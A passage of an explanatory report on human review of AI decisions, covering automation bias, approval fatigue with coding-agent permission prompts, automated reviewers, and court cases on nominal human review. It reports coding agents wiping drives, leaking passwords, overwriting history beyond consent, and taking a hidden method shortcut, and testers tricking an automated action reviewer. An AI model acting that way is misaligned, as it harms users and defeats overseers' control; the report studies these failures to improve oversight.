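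Part of this advantage is built into the design, because advice can't affect a judgment that someone has already given. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that bear more directly on the final decision, which is what matters in a workflow. In one, by Green and Chen, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its answer did better and followed it less, but it still influenced them somewhat.

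The remedy takes time because people have to decide twice, and it may also make them less likely to accept good advice. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. Seldom changing an answer protects people from a machine's mistakes, but it also means they gain little when the machine is right and they are wrong.

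Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer can fail altogether. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians gave up sound first answers when a failing AI disagreed. Reviewers also need a reason to trust their own judgment.

In the refund line, the employee could type an amount before the software showed her the agent's $60. If she saw only the order for a $60 set of cups, she would probably type 60 too, and the match would reassure her. The method can help only if she also has information that could lead her to a different amount, such as the complaint.

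### Prompts that force people to reflect

Answering first is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick acceptance so that people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis becomes final, and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative first. It also reviews an experiment in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions less than people who only saw explanations did. But the prompts that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

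The results don't hold in every study. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such interventions failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people an employer would most want the prompts to reach. *Who Does What?* says that some studies have even found that forcing functions make automation bias worse.

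Training people to reflect has had mixed results in medicine. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two studies, neither of which involved an AI. In one, teaching medical students to use forcing strategies didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. In the other, a randomised trial, mental health professionals who had learned about such errors made fewer of them.

None of the failed experiments exactly repeated a successful one, so the failures may reflect differences between tasks or people and don't prove the original results wrong. But a shop that added a box with the question "Why might this refund be wrong?" couldn't assume it would work. The shop could test the box by mixing cases from the accountant's file of missed errors into the queue and comparing the share of them the employee catches with and without it. It should also track her false alarm rate,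 since a person who has to think of an objection to every refund may start to believe some of the objections.

### How people and AI perform together

The experiments above are mostly small and concern particular tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader estimate by combining 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23; 95% interval, −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks that involved choosing between set options, which include most kinds of review, the effect size for this second comparison was −0.27.

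Much depended on who was better to begin with. When the people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. One set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
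|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule a machine. For example, people who couldn't spot fake reviews themselves were poorly equipped to notice when the AI had misjudged a review.

The 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and mostly used older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than generate text. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to find and read the papers. It covers 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53), but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure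 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models in it are probably well behind those in use now.

If the pattern continues, giving a person the final say will lower average performance more often as agents improve. This is a serious argument against routine review, but not a decisive one, because most reviewers are there for reasons other than raising average performance. The shop's employee makes refund decisions less accurate overall, but she is still worth having if wrong payments cost far more than wrong refusals.

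Both analyses also point towards giving the employee her own part of the task. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments divided the task between the person and the AI, and their average result, 0.22, was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. The shop could ask the employee how many cups broke, both to make her read the complaint and to let software calculate the refund from her answer. She would then contribute something the agents had got wrong instead of second-guessing a figure they usually get right.

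Reviewers may also do better if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better combined human–AI results. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't, perhaps because feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the results. But giving feedback would take the shop little extra work, since the accountant already finds some of the employee's mistakes and would only have to tell her about them.

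## What logs, incident reports and fieldwork show about agents in use

People who use agents at work answer permission prompts for months, with real files at risk, whereas volunteers in an experiment answer a few dozen about somebody else's business. The fullest records of how people handle these prompts come from companies that make coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's own computer. These agents have usually asked permission before running a command or changing a file.

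### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading, which it attributes to approval fatigue.

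The rate alone can't establish this, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval for actions outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate model, which is not subject to fatigue, gives that approval. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to this model, and it approved 713 of them, or 99%, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Yet the same model refused 90% of the actions in a test of synthetic cases where an agent had gone too far.

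The 97% also leaves out every action that didn't trigger a prompt. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python code to run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. People who do this no longer review each action, whatever their approval rate on the remaining prompts.

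Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a job. Anthropic infers from this that people scrutinise plans more than permission prompts. That is plausible, since a plan describes the job in terms the user cares about. But a plan is also a draft, and a user may reject one only because they prefer another approach. Plans might also deserve rejection more often than commands do.

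### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

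The reasons for interrupting only partly fit this account. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. The comparison is also between different people. Those who have reached 750 sessions evidently like the product. They may have trusted it from the start, or they may now give it harder jobs that need more correction. A count of interruptions also leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

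Interviews with developers cast more doubt on the idea that they watch their agents work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. The users rarely monitored an agent as it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They preferred to divide a job into small tasks and check the results afterwards. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long, which suggests that users can interrupt an agent without having followed its work. The interviews don't refute Anthropic's reading, since 12 of the 17 users worked at one technology company and agents have changed a good deal since then.

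Harder tasks seem to get less human involvement. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

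Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are requests for approval. So the person often supplies missing information, which people can do without vigilance. This works only if the agent can detect what information it lacks.

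### One dangerous command

To find out whether people read the prompts, somebody has to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a model decides whether each action may run. The published totals imply this breakdown:

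| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 86% of the unsafe commands, while auto mode approved 11%. If the testers had also checked the commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only 6 of the 116 unsafe ones.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in general. If the testers' overall refusal rate was similar, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

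This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, but it has gaps. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. A long run of harmless prompts also makes a bad one unexpected, as in the baggage experiments, so rarity may explain part of the apparent fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic, which was about to make auto mode the default, reports no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment.

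Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to the job, and the percentages would also shift if one mode triggered more false flags than the other.

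### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when protection fails. It covers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

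Some of the harm was severe. Agents wiped whole drives, overwrote working code with placeholders and leaked passwords. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

Zhong and colleagues found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but gave too little information to support a decision, so six reports must have involved both. A typical example is a request to run "python3 setup.py". This is a routine way to install software, but the user is approving whatever the file contains, and the prompt would be the same for a harmless file and a malicious one.

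The other causes were more common. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218. In 28 cases, the agent lost an instruction from the user when the software condensed a long session. A user approving actions one by one would notice this kind of context loss within a single agent only if they remembered the instruction.

The 80 reports involving automatic approval make up 28% of the sample, and Claude Code's users approved everything automatically in 20% to over 40% of their sessions. A share of about this size might be expected even if automatic approval made no difference, so the reports don't show that it is dangerous. The comparison can't show that it is safe either, because the two groups of users don't match and many reports concern a flaw that a researcher demonstrated. Measuring the risk would require knowing how many sessions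 of each kind ended without harm.

A collection of failures also leaves out the prompts that worked. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder has no reason to report it on GitHub. Leaks that victims didn't notice are probably missing too. The 290 reports can show how reviews fail and that some prompts are impossible to answer well, but they don't measure how often either happens.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that moves most of the user's review to the end of the task. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has seen which files would change and accepts or discards them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of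 a password.

### The fly that stood in for the others

People who review an agent's final result can still miss a bad method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

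Examining the agent's method showed that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. Suppose five flies moved at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, the same as the third fly's, so an agent that used only that fly would report the correct average. If it used only the first fly, it would report 4. Someone who saw only the result of 10 could not tell which method the agent had used, and the same shortcut could give a wrong average for the next set of flies.

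A second problem was harder to see. The lead researcher liked to check an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. But Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages without adjusting the numbering attaches every label to the wrong frame of the video. The plot is useful for catching the errors it was designed to reveal, but it misses this one because the lines still alternate.

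These scientists had unusual advantages. They had set the tasks themselves, knew roughly what the answers should be, and had time to study the agents' records. Someone using an agent for a new analysis has no accepted range of answers to compare its results with. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) offers a glimpse of that situation. Its ten scientists used an agent on their own tissue data, and they sometimes had to do extra work in other programs to get the evidence they needed to judge its results.

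People who oversee agents can't realistically read everything the agents write. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading. They argue that developers tend to give people ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and put less effort into helping them see when to intervene.

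### Reviewing agents' code at work

Software teams have long had a review stage, in which a programmer submits a change as a *pull request* and a colleague examines it before the team merges it into the product. Agents now write many of these requests. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without any review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for people's pull requests was about 14%.

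Many recorded reviews of agents' pull requests come from other agents, so a recorded review doesn't always mean human oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 58% had been reviewed only by other agents, 34% by agents and people, and 8% only by people. About a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent. The records may understate human attention, since a maintainer can read code without commenting, or overstate it, since an approval takes one click.

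*Who Approved This?* (2026) examined these clicks at a financial technology start-up. Reviewers asked for changes on 12 of 442 pull requests (2.7%) before the company introduced a review gate and 18 of 344 (5.2%) after. The difference could be due to chance, and neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code. One engineer said their routine was to "answer agent work with agent review" and then check the findings. A person who checks an agent's findings won't necessarily look for problems the agent missed.

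The same engineer also caught a faulty test written by an agent. It passed the company's automated checks but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own computer, and the team fixed it before merging. On another occasion, the engineer approved two pull requests on condition that somebody first corrected a misleading figure. The platform had no way to record a condition, so it logged two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the correction.

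The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found agents' code harder to judge than their own because they hadn't written it, and each time an agent fixed one fault, they had to review the whole change again in case the fix had altered something else. To save time, some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was right if it passed the tests. The flaky test at the start-up shows how relying on passing tests can fail.

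### How often to ask a person

Several companies have concluded that people should answer fewer prompts. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Auto mode blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that such laws would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

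Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, similarly says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that people who approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to emergency room nurses, who answer every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually miss a real emergency. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, limits what it can do, and holds the person who deployed it responsible for the results.

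The Next Web presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing, though they favour different approaches. A Google executive described cyber defence led by AI and supervised by people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to build their accumulated judgment into AI systems instead of putting a human checkpoint at every step. IBM warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", which is close to Elish's point about crumple zones. These are statements of policy and experience, and none includes a measurement of how fast reviewers decline. Anthropic's experiment supports Brandwine on that point, at least for routine commands in a coding session.

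A common compromise is *graduated oversight*, in which routine actions run automatically and a person sees only those that are risky or uncertain. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, describes a set-up where the agent can reach expected websites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose software at the shop picked out 100 of the 1,000 refunds for the employee to check, including 16 of the 20 wrong ones. At her usual rates, she would stop 11 wrong refunds instead of 14, but she would refuse only 8 good ones instead of 98, and the work would take 50 minutes instead of 8.3 hours. She could use some of the time she saved to read the complaints. Errors would also be more common, at 16% of her cases instead of 2%, so she might miss a smaller share of them. If she caught 14 of the 16, she would match her old total.

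The other 4 wrong refunds would go out without anyone seeing them, and the $60 refund for the broken cup might well be among them. A rule that escalated only expensive or doubtful refunds wouldn't catch it, because the sum isn't large and the agent had no reason to doubt it.

### The case for asking often

Anthropic's own results give a good reason to keep a person involved. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, auto mode let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history, and the model has to infer what the user already knows they meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews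 every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

This argument is strongest when the approver is also the person who gave the instructions. The shop's employee has no private knowledge of what a customer wants, so she gains less from being asked. The argument also assumes careful reviewers, and results from the 1,053 testers suggest that few people review routine prompts carefully. Yan's participants, who had seen the day's goals, blocked the most overreach when they decided on every action, but their simulated day lasted only minutes.

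Automated reviewers have faults that a record of good results can hide. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a guarantee. Brandwine blames human inattention on the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, shared a warning that companies may likewise skip human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The idea alone therefore doesn't favour either human or automated review, because it implies that people will relax around any safeguard that seems to be working.

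Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry that people who are seldom asked to review an agent's work may lose the skill to do it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when they have to step in. Under graduated oversight, the shop's employee would see only difficult refunds and might forget what an ordinary one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. They don't defend the usual stream of prompts, which they blame for approval fatigue. Their position paper draws mainly on older kinds of automation and early studies of AI, so it gives a reason to expect reviewers' skills to decline but doesn't show how quickly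 this happens with agents.

Amazon's experience illustrates how the two positions can fit together. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the engineer in that case had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who reviews a finished change makes fewer decisions than someone who approves each command, and has more information for each decision. But a reviewer who relied on the same wiki would probably have approved that change too.

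## Court cases and investigations of nominal human review

AI companies publish approval rates partly because they sell the software that prompts for approval, but banks, insurers and taxi apps have little reason to describe how their reviewers work. Outsiders usually find out only when a witness must testify under oath or a former employee talks to a reporter. Three well-documented examples come from American mortgages, American health insurance and European ride-hailing. None involved agents built on language models, but in each, a person's approval was supposed to mean that someone had considered the case.

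### A minute for each foreclosure

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually submits an affidavit in which somebody swears to know what the borrower owes. When foreclosures surged after the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage companies had employees sign these affidavits in bulk, which became known as "robo-signing".

The best-known signer worked for GMAC Mortgage. He said under oath in 2010, in the Maine case *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury*, that he signed as many as 10,000 affidavits and other documents a month. That left about a minute for each if he did nothing else all day. Other people prepared the documents. He did not inspect the loan papers attached to them, and he did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents were notarized as if he had. He disclosed this because a lawyer helping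 the borrower for free asked him how he did his job.

The Maine court set aside the judgment against the borrower and found that the affidavit had been made in bad faith. The state's highest court upheld the order in 2011. GMAC's parent company called the defect technical and maintained that the facts in the affidavits were accurate. In 2012, five large mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement resolved allegations about much more than affidavits, so the sum is a poor measure of the harm the signing did.

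GMAC's defence may well have been true of most borrowers, who had in fact missed payments. Similarly, a reviewer who approves all of the shop's refunds is right 98% of the time. But the affidavit was meant to protect the exceptions, such as a borrower whose lender had the balance wrong, and a person who hasn't looked at the loan papers can't find those. The press made the signer the face of the scandal even though he had not designed the job, which makes him a fair example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

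### Cigna's medical directors

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. If Cigna's internal records are right, its doctors had far less than a minute for each review.

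For each test or treatment, the system lists the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the test on a claim doesn't match the diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign. According to former employees, the directors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

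Company documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds per claim, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but an internal spreadsheet also suggests that reviews were brief. It listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one director in January and February 2022, and former Cigna doctors said that it counted denials. Even if that director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the average would have been less than ten seconds per case. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet. The company sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

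The cost of careful review explains why nobody slowed down. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without examining them. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that. If careful review had been the only way to refuse these claims, Cigna might well have gone on paying them.

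Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment when a claim has the right codes and never prevents treatment, because the review happens afterwards. Cigna's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

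Even if Cigna's account is accurate, the directors could add little to the software's check, which had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis. A doctor looking at the same codes might notice an error in the list, but would seldom discover that a particular patient had a good reason for an unusual test, because that reason would be in the patient's file, not in the codes.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. This is one reversal among hundreds of thousands of denials, and nobody has published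 the share that were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who designed PxDx, said it simply let Cigna cheaply identify the claims it had a right to deny.

### What the Cigna court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on whether the case could continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

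According to the patients, their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors fulfilled this promise by using the system. Drozd held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading conflicts with the plan's plain language. The ruling settles what the wording means for now, but the claim that the directors did no more than push a button is still an allegation.

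The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six patients had not been through PxDx, because Cigna had submitted evidence that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and those three had no such letters. The patients argued that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but offered no evidence for this. Those three had apparently received some other kind of review, which suggests that it is hard for patients to tell how their claims were reviewed.

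The case has moved slowly since. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Under their proposed timetable, the two sides would still be filing arguments in March 2027 over whether the remaining patients can represent everyone in their position.

### Uber's risk team

The patients in California may eventually have to prove what Cigna's doctors did, whereas Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done.

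Four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, went to court in October 2020 after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020) reported Uber's reply that humans had been involved. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to also examine other facts to confirm or rule out fraud, so on paper they had both the information and the power to clear a driver.

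On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had made its decisions about three of the four drivers solely by automated means. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but did not show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures to show that the team talked to drivers before making temporary blocks permanent. Turner (2023), a note by the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, says the ruling overturned a lower court's decision on this point.

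Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had intervened, so the court rejected that driver's argument about automation. An interview is reasonable evidence because it can bring out facts the software doesn't have, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was prepared to change the outcome. For the other three drivers, the court did not establish that the staff in Kraków ignored the cases, or how long they spent on them, so Uber might have won with the same reviewers if it had had better records.

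Uber then failed to comply fully with the court's orders to give drivers information. In October 2023, a court imposed €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound, an EU agency.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824.99 million, on Uber for automated suspensions of drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) reports that the violations lasted from 2018 to 2022. Uber said it had ended the policies years ago, now uses human reviews,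 and would appeal.

The fine and the 2023 ruling are compatible, because a company can have reviewers for permanent fraud bans and none for temporary ones. A newer collective claim, by WIE International, alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human intervention. Nobody could sensibly approve each of those decisions in the time a passenger is willing to wait, so adding a reviewer would not solve the problem even if the allegation is correct.

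### How the law separates involvement from a signature

The Amsterdam court was applying Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 protects people from decisions that a company makes *solely* by automated means, if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Metikoš (2023) describes this as a prohibition. It has exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly consented, but the company must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

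The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In their 2018 guidelines on the article, European regulators warned companies not to fabricate human involvement. They required a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. BDK Advokati draws the same lesson from the Uber ruling. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also calls for reviewers with genuine authority to overrule an algorithm.

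In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to the scoring that precedes a lending decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. When a bank turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant could have been stuck between a bank that couldn't explain the score and an agency that said it hadn't made the decision.

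Under this test, adding a person at the end doesn't help if that person nearly always follows the score and has little other information to consider. But a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the review is nominal, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, sets much the same expectations as the European guidelines, including that reviewers can go against a recommendation and that they weigh other factors.

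The Act also made the distinction less important. British companies can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people, let them respond, and offer human intervention on request. They therefore have less to gain from pretending that somebody reviewed a decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed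 these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

### The refund approver under these tests

Most of this law would not apply to the shop's employee. Refunds aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and $60 is probably too little to count as a significant effect, though a lawyer might argue that refusing money the shop legally owes has a legal effect. If the tests did apply, her review of the broken cup would probably fail them. She has the authority to refuse and presumably the competence, but she never sees the complaint, which is relevant data.

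The stakes are higher if the shop also lets independent traders sell through its website and its agents propose closing the accounts of traders they suspect of fraud. If the employee approves the prompt "close account 318, fraud score 91", the trader could lose their livelihood, as Uber's drivers did.

If the trader sued under Article 22, the shop would have to show that the employee did more than click. Its log would contain her name, a time and the word "approved", and it could not show that anyone had spoken to the trader, because nobody had. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the court might treat the score as the decision, because the employee had no other information. In Britain, her reliance on profiling would count against the shop, but the shop could stop claiming human involvement and offer the trader a human review afterwards.

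If the shop showed its reviewer the complaints and the trader's reply, gave her time to read them, and recorded her reasons, it would probably pass all these tests. She could still approve every closure. The tests concern her authority, her competence and what she considers, but none requires her to catch a minimum share of mistakes, so a company can comply without ever finding out whether its reviewer catches any. The Amsterdam judges came closest to checking this when they looked for examples and figures.

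### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

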